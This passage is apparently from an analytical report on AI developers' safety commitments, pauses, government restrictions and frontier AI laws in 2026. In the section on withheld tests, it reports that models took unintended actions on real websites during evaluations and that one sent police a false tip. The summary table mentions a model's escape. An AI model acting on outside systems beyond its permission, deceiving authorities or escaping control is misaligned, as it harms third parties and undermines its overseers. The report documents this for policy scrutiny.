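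A 14-day wait might have little effect. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 50% faster than the old one. If they keep using the old model during the wait, they get through work that would have taken a little over 9 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by less than 5 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by 20 to 30 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90. Now that the details are known, he thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure, and he wants the car to stop. If AI needed six more generations to become extremely dangerous, six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

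Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so great. The short wait may still be useful as a precedent. Embedded evaluators could easily check it, and a law could later lengthen it and apply it to everyone. But the wait Anthropic adopted is less than a quarter of the minimum its chief executive recommends, which is a fairly direct measure of how much restraint the company was willing to show alone.

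By then, OpenAI would have found it harder to slow down. *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had not grown since September. Stalled revenue gives a company a strong reason to release its next model soon.

#### Models and tests held back

Developers also restrict who can use some of their models' capabilities. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without some of those safeguards, and only organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use it. Anthropic loses some sales this way, but it still earns money from the model.

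In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had found that Claude, during tests and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The suspension makes tests less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how its models behave. Anthropic also acted only after the models had interfered with other people's systems.

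### Limits that governments imposed

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

These events came soon after an executive order called for a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

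The June order is evidence against the idea that AI models quickly become too entrenched to switch off. A government removed two leading models from the market, and society managed without them for 19 days. But customers could turn to rival models, so a longer withdrawal of every leading model would be a much harder test. The order also shows that an administration opposed to AI safety laws will still restrain a company when it sees a threat to national security.

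In early December the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited by Ghosts in the Machine. On 5 December the two companies announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and that they were withholding their methods. The agency had sought similar restraint from academics in 1979, but the resulting agreement eventually collapsed. Two companies are easier to coordinate than a whole field of researchers, but that advantage may last only until another company's models find the same weaknesses.

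#### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI have so far mainly required transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.

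The EU AI Act's rules for developers of the most capable general models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Under a voluntary code that helps companies comply, developers should go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they propose themselves.

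These laws are based partly on the voluntary frameworks. Anthropic takes some credit for this, and Williams and Freund agree that the frameworks were a foundation for all three. This is an achievement of the early promises, and it could last even though Anthropic has decided to weaken its own policy.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to violate its published framework, but the developer can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so California can't necessarily enforce promises in its RSP.

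*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. States could still pass stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Such a law would remove Anthropic's main reason for not pausing, at least where American rivals are concerned.

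### The charge that Anthropic is not safe

On 18 November, around the time Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

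The criticism hurts Anthropic because much of it comes from former allies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that the AI safety community was once Anthropic's closest ally. But singling out Anthropic can mislead, because it published its promises in enough detail for others to notice when it changed them, while a developer that made no promises can't be criticized for breaking them.

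Amodei's second essay, published 12 days after the statement, defends Anthropic's record. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission, and that its good practices spread through a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. According to Amodei, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have told them.

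The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but doubts the strategy. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company trying to lead on safety by building the most capable models draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the second race does more harm than the first does good. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can have some influence on others without being in the lead, which weakens the case for staying in front.

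Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Like Philip Morris's 1954 promise, this leaves the company to judge whether the condition has been met. Outsiders may find Anthropic's promise easier to check, because METR's evaluators now have access to its work. The evaluators can report what they see but can't make Anthropic stop.

### The record so far

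| Safeguard | What happened | Cost to the developer | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Held since May 2025, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard | Reasonable, according to Anthropic | Difficulty of guarding against skilled insiders |
| Published safety frameworks | 12 companies had one by early 2026; at least eight Seoul signatories did not | Low | No penalty at first; some laws now require them |
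| OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research | OpenAI disbanded the team within a year | A fifth of the computing power it had secured, over four years | Probably competing demand from products |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | Possibly its place among the leaders | Rivals without the same limit, and little federal regulation |
| OpenAI's pause in frontier training | Began by August 2026; a new flagship followed in November | Not public | A model's escape, then stalled revenue |
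| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | Due to last until at least January 2027 | At least six weeks, and the work of more than 100 staff | Competition and new shareholders on one side, critics on the other |
| Anthropic's wait before using new models for AI research | Adopted in November 2026 at 14 days, against the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends | Probably a few days per model | Competition |
| White House accord | Too recent to judge | Low | Public alarm, but no penalty for breaking it |
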